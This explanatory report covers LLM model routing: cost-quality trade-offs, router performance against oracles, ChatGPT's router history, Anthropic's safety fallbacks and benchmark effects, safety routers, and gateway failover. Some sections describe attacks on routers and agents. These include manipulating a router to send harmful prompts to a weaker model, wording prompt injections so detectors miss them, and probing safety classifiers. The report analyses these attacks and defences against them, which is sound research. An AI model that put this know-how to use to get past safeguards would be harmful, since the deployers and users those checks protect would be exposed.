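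Routers can also use a cascade, as Anthropic's classifiers do. The cheap model answers first, and the strong model gets the query only if a scoring program rates that answer below a threshold. Unlike the other methods, a cascade bases its choice on an actual answer. However, users with hard questions wait for two models, and a fluent wrong answer may get a high score.

### Weighing quality against cost

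A router that predicts success still needs a rule for when a better answer is worth paying for. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, use a common one. The router picks the model with the highest value of:

U = (1 − λ) × p − λ × c

Here *p* is the predicted chance that the model answers correctly, and *c* is the cost of the call on a scale from 0 to 1. The deployer sets λ, also between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the router ignores cost, and at λ = 1 it always picks the cheapest model.

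Suppose a strong call has a cost of 1, a cheap call has a cost of 0.1, and λ is 0.2:

| Query | Cheap model | Strong model | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | p = 0.90, U = 0.70 | p = 0.95, U = 0.56 | Cheap |
| Hard | p = 0.30, U = 0.22 | p = 0.80, U = 0.44 | Strong |

The router sends the easy query to the cheap model even though the strong model is slightly more likely to answer it correctly. It would choose the strong model for that query only if λ were below about 0.05.

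### What misrouted queries cost

Now suppose that a cheap call costs 1, a strong call costs 10, and the router sends 70% of traffic to the cheap model. The average cost per query is:

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7

If a strong model costs 10 times as much per query as a cheap one, a router that sends 30% of queries to the strong model and the rest to the cheap one costs 63% less than using the strong model for everything (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7, compared with 10). A cascade that passes the same 30% to the strong model costs slightly more (1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4) because it calls the cheap model for every query.

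The effect on quality depends on which queries make up the 70%. Suppose 70% of queries are easy and both models get 95% of those right. On the hard 30%, the strong model gets 80% right and the cheap one 40%.

| Policy | Average cost | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model for everything | 10 | 90.5% |
| Cheap model for everything | 1 | 78.5% |
| Router that sorts perfectly | 3.7 | 90.5% |
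| Router that misroutes a third of the hard queries | 3.7 | 86.5% |
| Random choice, 70% to the cheap model | 3.7 | 82.1% |

The imperfect router sends a third of the hard queries to the cheap model and an equal number of easy ones to the strong model. Accuracy drops by four points but the bill stays the same, so a deployer who watches only spending won't notice the drop.

Those four extra errors per 100 queries can easily cost more than the router saves. If a call to the strong model costs one cent, routing 100 queries saves 63 cents, or about 16 cents for each extra wrong answer. A wrong answer about a refund that leads to a phone call with staff would cost the shop far more than 16 cents.

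### How close do routers come to the oracle?

Researchers usually compare a router with the best single model and with an oracle, an imaginary router that picks a model that will succeed whenever there is one. Li and colleagues did this for two groups of models, using about 391,000 scored answers from 21 datasets.

| Method | 20 small models, 15 datasets | 13 flagship models, 10 datasets |
|---|---|---|
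| Random choice | 48.8% | 53.5% |
| Best single model | 68.0% (Qwen3-8B) | 66.0% (GPT-5) |
| Best router | 71.9% | 68.6% |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 73.1% | 69.2% |
| Oracle | 91.6% | 85.7% |

The best router beat the best single model by about four points among the small models and by less than three among the flagships. The oracle scored 17 to 20 points higher than the best router. Some routers did worse than using no router. RouterDC, for example, scored 61.3% with the small models, well below Qwen3-8B alone.

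Good routers seem to work mainly by recognising the subject of a query, since none did better on average than using one well-chosen model for each dataset. Among the flagship models, most of the gain from routing came from one software-repair dataset, where GPT-5 solved 17% of tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 35%. A fixed rule that sent only those tasks to Claude would have raised GPT-5's average by 1.9 points, compared with 2.6 for the best router.

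More elaborate routers had little advantage over simpler ones. MODEL-SAT, a router with about 14 billion parameters, scored 71.88% when choosing among smaller models of seven to nine billion parameters each. Avengers, which uses clustering and trains no neural network, scored 71.94%.

The one commercial router in the comparison did badly. OpenRouter gives access to many companies' models and can choose one automatically. It averaged 49.7% on the nine datasets where it had a score, while GPT-5 averaged 65.6%, even though GPT-5 was one of the models it could choose. It cost about 23% less than GPT-5. The test used OpenRouter's December 2025 list of models, so its current router may perform differently.

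Lu and colleagues found the same pattern with 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. On average, only 0.22 points separated the top five methods, and the best results were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. The nearest-neighbour method averaged 76.95%, compared with the leader's 77.01%. Some pairs of routers picked different models for up to 70% of queries but had similar scores, because each router got right roughly as many of the queries that the other got wrong.

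### Why the query reveals so little

Suppose two models each answer a different half of a shop's warranty questions correctly, and nothing in a question's wording shows which model will get it right. An oracle scores 100% because it picks the model after the results are known. A router that has only the question can't score more than 50%, however well its developers train it.

Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, express this difference in two formulas. Let R be 1 if a model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let Z be everything the router has to go on before it chooses. Then:

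best possible router = E[ max E(R | Z) ]

oracle = E[ max R ]

E means an average, and each maximum is taken over the available models. The router has to pick the model with the best average result on queries that look like this one. The oracle picks the model with the best actual result on each query, so its score can never be lower than the router's. In the warranty example, the router scores 0.5 and the oracle scores 1.

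Shihab and colleagues then tested eight small models on four sets of 200 to 300 questions. The oracle beat the best single model by 9.7 to 30.7 points. The best router that used only the prompt recovered 7.5% to 14.4% of that lead. These gains were so small that a stricter analysis, which allowed for the number of policies tested, could not confirm any improvement over the best single model.

The failures are concentrated in hard queries, which Lu and colleagues define as those that no more than about 30% of the models answer correctly. These made up between 9% and 43% of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap between routers and the oracle. On hard queries, the routers kept choosing the models with the best overall records, although the correct answer often came from a different model.

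Routers can also be tested on pairs of models in which one answers a query correctly and the other doesn't. On Lu and colleagues' benchmark, the nearest-neighbour router ranked the correct model higher in 66.5% of these pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. They then increased the training set from 23,000 queries to 302,000, used a larger text encoder and retrained eight routers end to end. On average, the correct model still ranked higher in only 68% of pairs. Accuracy rose by 1.24 points but remained 13.3 points below the oracle.

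More data of the same kind therefore looks unlikely to close the gap. Lu and colleagues suggest giving the router evidence from an attempt at the query, such as part of a model's answer or a measure of its confidence. A cascade already does this, but it needs a good scorer. In Li and colleagues' tests, a cascade from Qwen3-235B to GPT-5 averaged 59.7% at 47% of GPT-5's cost. Randomly sending 44% of queries to GPT-5 and the rest to Qwen would have cost the same and averaged about 60.2%.

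### How much of the gap is luck or task type?

The oracle's score also includes some luck. A model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time, and the usual oracle counts a query as solved if any model's recorded answer is right. Suppose ten models each have a 10% chance of answering a question, independently of one another. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

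A router that has to choose one model in advance would succeed only 10% of the time. Teng-Ruei Chen's *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (2026) uses 30 answers per question from each of 11 open models to estimate how much luck raises the score of an oracle, which chooses with hindsight. If the models' answers vary independently, luck added 0.4 points on school mathematics, 3.5 on competition mathematics and 5.1 on graduate-level science.

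When models are nearly identical, luck can explain almost all of the apparent gain from choosing the best one for each problem. In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) studied five versions of one model that differed only in the random seed used for training. They measured the share of problems that a version could solve at least 10% of the time. Choosing the best version for each problem seemed to raise that share by 11.3 percentage points, but chance alone reproduced 9.6 of those points. Routers built on these versions brought no detectable improvement. In a separate control using models with predictable specialities, a router achieved about half of the gain available from choosing the best model for each problem.

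Among models that really differ, much more of the gap remains after correcting for luck. When Lu and colleagues used the majority result of ten answers instead of a single answer, about 93% of it remained. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, corrected for luck across 21 models and 16 benchmarks, and their oracle still averaged 88.8%, compared with 82.4% for the best model on each benchmark. Most of these researchers work for Martian, a company that develops model routers. The 88.8% is an upper limit that no working router has reached.

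Much of the remaining gap may come down to the type of task. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, ran 14 recent models twice on 294 questions, which covered seven types of task in Korean, English and Hindi. Counting only answers that were right both times, the best single model solved 245 questions and at least one model solved 274. That left 29 questions for a router to gain:

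- Assigning one model to each task type gained 21.
- Assigning models by language as well gained 2 more.
- The other 6, about 2% of all the questions, would need a router that can tell individual questions apart.

Rerunning the test changed 5.4% of the individual scores, so a gain of 2% would be hard to distinguish from noise. Lee also chose the best model for each task type on the same questions used to measure the gain, which probably makes fixed assignments look better than they would on new questions. Each task type came from a single source, so some of the differences may reflect that source's format.

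### When routing saves money

Saving money is easier than matching the oracle, because the router only needs to recognise queries that a cheap model can handle, rather than find the one model that can solve a hard query. Queries that a cheap model can handle are common. In four of Lu and colleagues' five benchmarks, at least 84% of queries were easy by their definition.

The best router in Li and colleagues' tests matched GPT-5's accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. Lee's fixed table did even better, although it has the same weakness of using one set of questions for choosing models and scoring the results. The version Lee adopted, which used price to decide between closely matched models, solved 262 questions for $3.33, while the best single model solved 245 for $7.69. Fowler and colleagues calculate that perfect choices could match the best model's accuracy at 85% lower cost, but this is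 again an upper limit.

All these savings are measured against sending every query to a strong model. A deployer that already uses a cheap model by default will usually pay more after adding a router, because the router moves some queries to a stronger model. ChatGPT's free service was in that position.

### The rise and retreat of ChatGPT's router

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons before it answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router considered the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on data that included users' manual model switches, their preferences between responses and measured correctness. Smaller versions of the models took over once a user reached a usage limit. OpenAI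 planned to merge the models into one.

Many users reacted angrily, although routing was only one of the causes. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, noted that the older models disappeared from a user's account as soon as GPT-5 arrived. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported complaints about the loss of favourite models, worse performance and a lack of control. OpenAI said it had fixed faulty routing, and by 12 August it had brought back the older GPT-4o for all paying users.

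The router increased the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. These figures come from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and are reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. At the prices in the earlier example, moving 7% of calls from a cheap model to a strong one raises the average cost from 1 to 1.63.

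On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on its free and low-cost Go plans to the reasoning model. These users then got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes a release note that describes the change as a way "to maximize choice". The change also ended the routing of distressed users to a reasoning model. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

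OpenAI said that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. An unnamed source told WIRED that the slow reasoning models had reduced ChatGPT's number of daily users. A router can pick the model most likely to be right and still annoy people who don't want to wait several minutes, so neither explanation means that the router misjudged which questions were hard. The decision rule given earlier has no term for waiting time, and cost is a poor substitute. In one of Li and colleagues' comparisons, two models with similar accuracy and cost took an estimated 32 and 262 seconds to respond.

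During 2026, OpenAI gradually gave users more direct control. The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection* describes a menu of Instant, Thinking and Pro, with automatic switching as an option in the settings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, a mid-year help page, still called the product "a single auto-switching system". By August, paying users had a slider for reasoning effort, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*. Free users were getting a "Think" button, which made the small default model reason for longer but didn't switch them to a stronger one.

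In late 2026, the model that answers a ChatGPT user depends mostly on the user's plan and chosen setting. AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Models Explained* (2026), a software vendor's guide checked in October, lists GPT-6 Luna for free users and the stronger GPT-6 Sol for Plus subscribers. Plus subscribers can choose between Instant, Medium and High, and Pro subscribers also get higher levels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* adds that the company is introducing the newer GPT-6.2 for Instant and Thinking.

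Some automatic routing remains. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* states that Instant no longer moves to a higher thinking level by itself on those plans, except in workspaces set up for specialised medical routing. Older models may still redirect requests automatically for safety or for personal finance features.

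## What happens to safety when another model answers?

A system can switch models for safety by sending a sensitive request to a model that handles it more carefully, as ChatGPT has done with messages from people in distress. It can also send a dangerous request to a model that can do less harm with it, as Anthropic does with questions about hacking. If ChatGPT's router misses a sign of distress, a vulnerable person gets the ordinary model, whereas a hacker whose attack gets past Anthropic's classifier gets the strongest one.

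A router that considers only cost can also change how safe the replies are, although nobody intended it to.

### Distressed users of ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing a safety router in ChatGPT in September 2025. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described it in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, the router could switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations. It routed each message separately, and each switch was temporary.

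Turley's explanation came after people who had chosen the older GPT-4o complained strongly that ChatGPT had switched them to another model without telling them. Turley said that ChatGPT would reveal the active model "when asked", but a person in distress is unlikely to think of asking. An unexplained change of tone could also upset them. However, someone in a crisis might read a notice about the switch as a rejection.

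According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), the router had been sending messages that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models. By October, OpenAI had changed it to send these messages to GPT-5 Instant, which could respond more quickly, when people were using the automatic setting or a non-reasoning model. Mental health experts had guided the updates, which were meant to help ChatGPT calm a conversation and point people to crisis services. A model prepared for such conversations may therefore be the more careful choice even if it doesn't reason for longer.

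Neither the statement nor the document gives the router's error rates or compares outcomes for people it switched to another model with outcomes for similar people it didn't switch. OpenAI might have achieved the same benefit by training every model to handle distress well, which would also protect the people a router misses.

### Where Claude sends a flagged request

Anthropic falls back to another model for requests that could be more dangerous if its strongest models answered them. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* covers Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* covers the models one level below those.

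| Type of request | From a Fable model | From Opus 5.5 | From Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive hacking, such as writing exploits | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology with both harmless and harmful uses, such as virology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| A few tasks in building frontier language models | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

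Where Fable sends a request depends on what each model can do. Anthropic considers Opus 5 too weak at long, original biological research to need extra restrictions for that work. But Opus 5 is good enough at hacking to have its own fallback, so Fable sends hacking requests straight to the older Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 also has safeguards and may refuse the request.

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic also sent requests to Opus 4.8 if it suspected distillation, which means collecting a model's outputs to train a competing model. It now blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning instead of sending them to another model. For the other categories, Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus was a far better experience than a refusal. The safety argument is that a flagged request gets no more dangerous help than an older model would give. This limit doesn't apply to requests that the classifiers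 miss.

Anthropic's own apps notify the user of the switch and label the reply with the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user selects Fable again. After the user switches back, the original request is still in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation and they decide what to do.

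The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so a user can lose access to Fable because of a web page they have never seen. Checking only the latest message would avoid this, but an attacker could then evade the check by putting the request in a file.

### What developers have to set up

Developers who use Fable through the API have to configure fallback themselves. Otherwise a flagged request gets no answer, and the refusal can be easy to miss. In an example from Anthropic's developer documentation, the response has a success code (HTTP 200), empty content, a stop reason of "refusal" and a category such as "cyber". An application that checks only for error codes would show the customer a blank message. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* warns that refusals are much more common than on earlier Claude models, and tells customers to handle them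 as a main type of response.

Letting developers choose whether to use a fallback model is useful because those who have tested their prompts and tools only with Fable may prefer a clear refusal to an answer from an untested model. Developers who configure a fallback still need to handle refusals, because the fallback model may be over its usage limit. The API then skips it and may suggest a model to retry.

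A refusal can also interrupt a long task. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports tests of the model on biological data analysis. On several of the benchmarks, most refusals came after the model had started work. In the median case, it had written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. The developer can lose that progress unless a fallback model takes over, and the fallback then has to continue from the first model's half-finished work.

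The bill depends on when and why the classifier blocked the request. If it blocked the request before any output, Anthropic charges for the request if the category is biology, distillation or frontier model development, but not if it is hacking. If it stopped a reply partway through, the customer pays for the input and the text written so far. Anthropic charges separately for the fallback model's answer, although a credit covers the cost of loading the conversation into that model's cache.

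Suppose a developer sends a biology question with 10,000 tokens of context, and the answer is 1,000 tokens long. At Fable 5's launch prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, an answer from Fable costs 15 cents. Opus 4.8 cost half as much per token, so its answer costs 7.5 cents. If the classifier flags the question before Fable replies, and Anthropic charges for all the input, the total is:

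10 + 7.5 = 17.5 cents

The developer pays about 17% more for the weaker model's answer than Fable's own answer would have cost.

### Should users be able to see the switch?

As a safeguard, Anthropic initially made some of Fable 5's answers less effective without telling users. It did this when classifiers detected work on frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported on the paragraph describing this safeguard in the model's 319-page system card, which describes its safety tests.

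Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes a further estimate that fewer than 0.1% of organisations would send most of the affected requests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the restriction exists because Fable could help other developers build systems as risky as Anthropic's own without comparable safeguards.

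The reaction was hostile, even among people who usually support Anthropic's safety work. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the hidden limits "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it supported the view that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own frontier research, an objection that applies equally to a visible restriction.

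Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and announced that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as requests about hacking and biology do. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

Willison also quotes Anthropic's explanation of the original decision. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand probing. A hidden one can target requests more narrowly, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false positives. This is an advantage, because a visible safeguard needs a wider safety margin and so flags more harmless requests.

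The main problem with secretly weakening answers is that anyone who gets a poor answer about machine learning has to wonder whether Anthropic weakened it on purpose. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that openly switching to another model would be less disruptive, even if it happened ten times as often. In a million requests, that would mean 3,000 open switches instead of 300 secretly weakened answers. Users who were switched would know it and would still get an answer from a good model. With secret weakening, some users might rely on bad advice, and the rest couldn't be sure that their own answers hadn't been weakened.

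The case against hiding a safeguard seems stronger for deployers. If a model's answers get worse without notice, a deployer can't tell whether the cause is a safeguard or a bug in its own application, and may spend days looking for a bug that doesn't exist.

Anthropic now also discourages probing by charging for early refusals in some categories, including frontier model development. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards by making each failed attempt cost the attacker money. Anthropic chose these categories because they had the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, which suggests that a visible safeguard can become fairly precise with time.

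### What a benchmark score counts

Fallback also affects what a benchmark measures, because a score published for Fable 5 may include answers that Opus 4.8 wrote. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how different testers dealt with this.

| Published score | What the tester did with flagged tasks |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, index of ten tests: 64.9 | Counted Opus 4.8's answers |
| Vals AI, graduate-level science: 93.18% | Counted Opus 4.8's answers |
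| Vals AI, the same science test: 55.56% | Counted every refusal as a failure |
| Agents' Last Exam: 22.8% | Left them out |
| Agents' Last Exam: 17.6% | Counted only these tasks |
| Agents' Last Exam: 22.0% | Counted them together with all the others |

The two science scores differ by almost 38 percentage points, which is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly. Neither score measures how much science Fable 5 knows, because the higher one includes Opus 4.8's answers and the lower one counts Fable 5 as wrong on questions that the classifier blocked. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures made little difference (74.92% instead of 75.14%).

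Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its index with fallback turned on, so its score of 64.9 is for the combined service that customers could buy. That is the right measure for a deployer whose traffic resembles the test, but a researcher needs a score without the classifiers to judge how dangerous the underlying model is.

The figures for Agents' Last Exam don't quite fit together. If the composite score of 22.0% is an average over all tasks, then about 15% of the tasks must have fallen back to Opus 4.8:

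0.85 × 22.8 + 0.15 × 17.6 ≈ 22.0

Yet the article also gives a refusal rate of about 35%. Either that rate measures something else or one of the figures is wrong. Comparing 22.8% with 17.6% is also risky, because the classifier sorted the tasks into groups rather than assigning them at random.

Later models have the same problem. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that another model helped with 195 of the 262 tasks in one benchmark, SRE Bench. Counting those tasks as failures cut the score from 22.90% (60 tasks solved) to 10.69% (28 tasks). Fable 5.1 therefore solved 28 of the 67 tasks it worked on alone (42%), while only 32 of the 195 assisted tasks succeeded (16%). A reader could quote the model's score as 11%, 23% or 42%, depending on whether they count the assisted tasks as failures, include their actual results or exclude them.

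Artificial Analysis found that fallback models wrote about 4% of Fable 5.1's output tokens on its index, while the figure for Fable 5 was 8% of tasks. These numbers don't show that fallback halved, because one is a share of tokens and the other a share of tasks, and a flagged task may need a short answer or a long one.

Adding a classifier can change a benchmark score even when the model stays the same. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compared Fable 5 before and after its suspension, when Anthropic added the new hacking classifier. Its score on a software-engineering benchmark fell by about 10 points to 54.8%. Almost all of the drop came from debugging tasks that use logs and similar data from running systems, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. On a separate benchmark of professional tasks for agents, the score barely changed. These results are useful evidence from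 outside Anthropic of how much the new classifier lowered performance.

Testers can at least record which model wrote each answer. The UK's AI Security Institute has built this into its evaluation software, according to the institute's *Fallbacks*.

### Does a safety router beat one safe model?

Anthropic's fallback limits what a misuser can get from one very capable model. Another kind of safety router sends each request to whichever model in a pool is least likely to give a harmful reply. The alternative is to send every request to the single safest model. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) shows that a comparison of these two approaches depends heavily on how the researcher picks that single model.

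A researcher who already has the test results can pick the model that turned out to be safest on that test. Bhatti and Vaddina call the resulting level of harm a false floor, because a deployer has to pick a model before its customers' requests arrive, without those results. Routers don't have the results either, so comparing them with this floor makes them look worse than they are.

The effect is largest under distribution shift, when the requests in use differ from those used in development. Safety routers are likely to face this, because people keep finding new kinds of harmful request. Bhatti and Vaddina simulated this shift with stored replies from 44 models to 393 harmful requests in seven categories. They used some categories to tune the router and choose the single model, then tested both on the others. They counted a reply as harmful if either of two automated judges marked it so.

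| | Pool of 2 models | Pool of 44 models |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from the single model chosen with hindsight | 18.7% | 0.0% |
| Harm from the single model chosen in advance | 23.0% | 11.3% |
| Harm from the router | 22.3% | 8.2% |
| Router compared with the hindsight choice | +3.6 points | +8.2 points |
| Router compared with the advance choice | −0.7 points | −3.1 points |

In each round of testing, at least one of the 44 models gave no harmful replies, so the router could at best tie with the safest model. A deployer couldn't have known which model that would be. Compared with a model that a deployer could have chosen in practice, the router did slightly better on average.

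Bhatti and Vaddina break the difference into two parts:

excess harm = share of requests diverted × harm added per diverted request

A request counts as diverted if the router sends it to a model other than the single model in the comparison. All other requests get the same reply either way, so they don't affect the difference in harm. Suppose a router diverts 20% of requests, and the single model would have answered 10% of those harmfully, while the models the router chose answer 15% harmfully. The excess harm is 0.20 × 5 = 1 percentage point, or ten extra harmful replies per thousand requests. If the chosen models are safer on the diverted requests, the excess harm is negative.

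The same calculation shows how the router improved on the advance choice in the pool of 44. It chose a different model in two of the five rounds of testing, and harm in those rounds was 7.7 points lower on average. Over all five rounds:

0.4 × (−7.7) ≈ −3.1 points

In those two rounds, the router sent every request to the same model. It had picked a better single model rather than judging each request individually, which was typical under distribution shift. The tuned router used both models within a round in only 0.5% of the two-model pools tested, and it never used more than one model within a round in larger pools. The median difference between the router and the model chosen in advance was zero.

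Routing worked much better when the test requests came from familiar categories. In a separate run with familiar categories, choosing with hindsight lowered harm by only 0.3 points in pools of two, compared with 4.5 points under distribution shift, and the router did better than the hindsight choice. A safety router could therefore benefit a deployer whose harmful requests rarely change, though few deployers can count on that.

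The size of the hindsight effect is uncertain. In the pool of 44, it was 11.3 points with both judges combined but only 1.2 points with one judge alone. Three of seven safety datasets met the test that Bhatti and Vaddina set in advance. They also checked *LLMRouterBench*, the source of several routing results described earlier. Choosing its best single model with hindsight made no difference with the full pool of 20 models, so those results still stand.

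Using one very safe model for everything can also lead to more refusals of harmless requests. The least harmful of the 44 models in the pool refused such requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.

### Why agents gain so little from an early choice

A router usually chooses a model before an agent starts work, and so before the agent opens the e-mail or web page that contains an attack. Bhatti and Vaddina calculated that a perfect router of this kind would have reduced harm by at most two percentage points on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks with planted attacks.

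Part of the reason is that one model in the pool caused harm in only 0.2% of scenarios, which left a router little to improve. Most of the figures also cover a single family of attacks. The result shows that routing is unnecessary when one model is clearly the safest, but Bhatti and Vaddina had no dataset in which several models each resisted different attacks, so they couldn't test that case. Adding a defence reduced harm far more than a perfect router could. The strongest defence cut GPT-4o's harm rate from 47.7% to 6.8%.

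The study also simulated a system that hands a task to a fallback model whenever the first model fails to flag a hidden instruction. Most of the models rarely or never flagged one, so the fallback model handled 94% to 98% of tasks. An attacker who knew which model was running could choose wording that it was less likely to flag. For GPT-5.4, this lowered the share of attacks flagged from 22.6% to 3.0%.

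The effect on total harm depended on the fallback model. Harm fell by 4.9 to 10.6 points when the possible fallbacks included Claude Sonnet 4.6, which resisted all but one of the attack wordings. Without Sonnet, the same attacker raised harm by 2.3 to 8.9 points. Deployers should test a fallback model against the same attacks as the main model, since it may answer most of the risky requests.

These simulations combined complete stored runs. Bhatti and Vaddina found no study of switching models partway through a task under attack, although Claude's fallback can make such a switch.

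### When a router considers only cost

A router built to save money estimates the difficulty of a request without assessing its danger. It may therefore treat a harmful request in simple words as easy and send it to a cheap model that is more likely to comply.

In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a strong and a weak model with 250 harmful prompts, most disguised with known jailbreak techniques. GPT-4o, the strong model, gave harmful replies to 10.4% of the prompts, and Mixtral 8x7B, the weak model, to 76%. Zhang and colleagues then tested four routers, each set to send about half the prompts to each model. When nobody was trying to manipulate the routers, between 40.4% and 45.2% of the replies were harmful.

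Sending half the prompts to each model at random would give about 43%, so the routers were no real help in keeping harmful requests away from the weak model. The formula for excess harm shows why the increase was so large. One router had a harm rate of 42.8%, which is 32.4 points above GPT-4o's. It diverted half the prompts, so each diverted prompt added about 65 points:

0.5 × 65 ≈ 32 points

Both models are old, and a newer pair may differ less in safety. But a deployer that moves from one strong model to a router can quickly check for a difference by running the same harmful prompts through every model in the pool.

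Deliberate manipulation made the problem worse for some routers. In the worst case, an attacker redirected 92.4% of the harmful prompts that would otherwise have gone to GPT-4o, and the share of harmful replies rose from 42.8% to 73.4%. The same type of attack barely affected another router.

RerouteGuard, the defence that Zhang and colleagues built, is a small classifier that runs before the router. It pairs each new query with four ordinary ones and judges whether the two queries in each pair are of the same kind. If at least three of the four comparisons suggest manipulation, it blocks the query. The check takes about nine milliseconds.

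On the main test set, RerouteGuard cut the success of known attacks from at least 86% to zero. Attackers who had full access to its internal workings and adapted their method to it still succeeded about 30% of the time. RerouteGuard also wrongly blocked about 4% of difficult but legitimate queries, which most need the strong model. Among existing guardrails, Llama Guard did no better than guessing at this task, and Prompt Guard, a detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections, flagged nearly all the ordinary queries as well.

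Zhang and colleagues tested the defence on attacks that raise costs by sending easy queries to the strong model, but not on attacks that send harmful requests to the weak one, so the drop to zero may not hold for the second kind. RerouteGuard is designed to detect manipulation of the router, not to stop a plain harmful request that the router sends to the weak model without being manipulated. To guard against such requests, a deployer can check requests for harm before routing them, or admit a cheap model to the pool only if it would be safe enough to answer every request alone.

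## What does a gateway do, and what happens when a provider fails?

A router chooses a model before the call. If that model's provider then fails, a gateway can send the request to a different model, regardless of what the request contains. During an outage, a customer question that would normally go to a well-tested model may therefore go to a barely tested one.

### One call through the gateway

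Suppose the shop's support assistant sends a customer's question through a gateway. LiteLLM's *Life of a Request* describes the order of work in one product, and other gateways do much the same:

1. Check the application's own key. The assistant sends a "virtual key" that works only at the gateway, so it never holds the provider's key.
2. Check the budget, and reject the call if the key has used up its allowance.
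3. Apply rate limits, which cap requests and tokens per minute for the whole server, the key, the user and the team.
4. Choose a deployment, which is one running copy of a model.
5. Translate the request from OpenAI's format, which the application always uses, into the provider's. If the provider doesn't accept the web address of an image, for example, the gateway downloads the image and sends the data.
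6. Attach the provider's key and forward the request.
7. If the call fails, try again.
8. Return the reply, then count the tokens, add the cost to the key's total and write the log.

The gateway records the cost of each call after the customer has the reply, which saves time but means the budget check uses an old total. If a key has $1 left and 200 calls costing five cents each arrive together, all of them could pass the check before the gateway records the first charge, and the shop would spend $10. A cap on simultaneous calls limits this overshoot.

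Token counts can also be missing. Some providers report usage on a streamed reply only if the request includes a particular setting. LangWatch adds the setting when it is absent, but leaves it off if the application has disabled it. LangWatch deducts nothing from the budget for a stream with no reported tokens, so it advises deployers to set an alert for such streams.

LiteLLM lets a deployer set a separate budget for each model on each key, which limits the damage from a fault. For example, an agent stuck in a loop could use up its budget for an expensive model without stopping the deployer's other applications.

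### Retries, load balancing and failover

LiteLLM puts deployments with the same model name into a "model group". It spreads ordinary traffic across the group (load balancing) and retries a failed call on another deployment in the group. If those attempts also fail, it tries the next group on the deployer's list. LiteLLM calls this step "fallback", although it is failover. A retry can also change which model answers, because the deployer chooses the group's name and can give different models the same one.

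A gateway can switch providers most easily when it returns the reply in one piece, because it can discard a failed attempt before the customer reads any of it. If a streamed reply fails partway through, the customer has already seen some of it, and a second model may not continue it consistently.

### How much does a second provider help?

Suppose two providers are each available 99.5% of the time, and their failures are independent. The chance that both are down, and the resulting availability, are:

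0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025

1 − 0.000025 = 99.9975%

Over a 30-day month, one provider alone would be down for 3.6 hours, and the pair for about 65 seconds if the gateway switches instantly.

Real failures often have shared causes. Both providers may rent computers in the same cloud region, or one wrong gateway setting may break the connection to both. Suppose that a shared cause accounts for 0.1 percentage points of each provider's 0.5% downtime. The chance that both are down becomes:

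0.001 + 0.004 × 0.004 ≈ 0.00102

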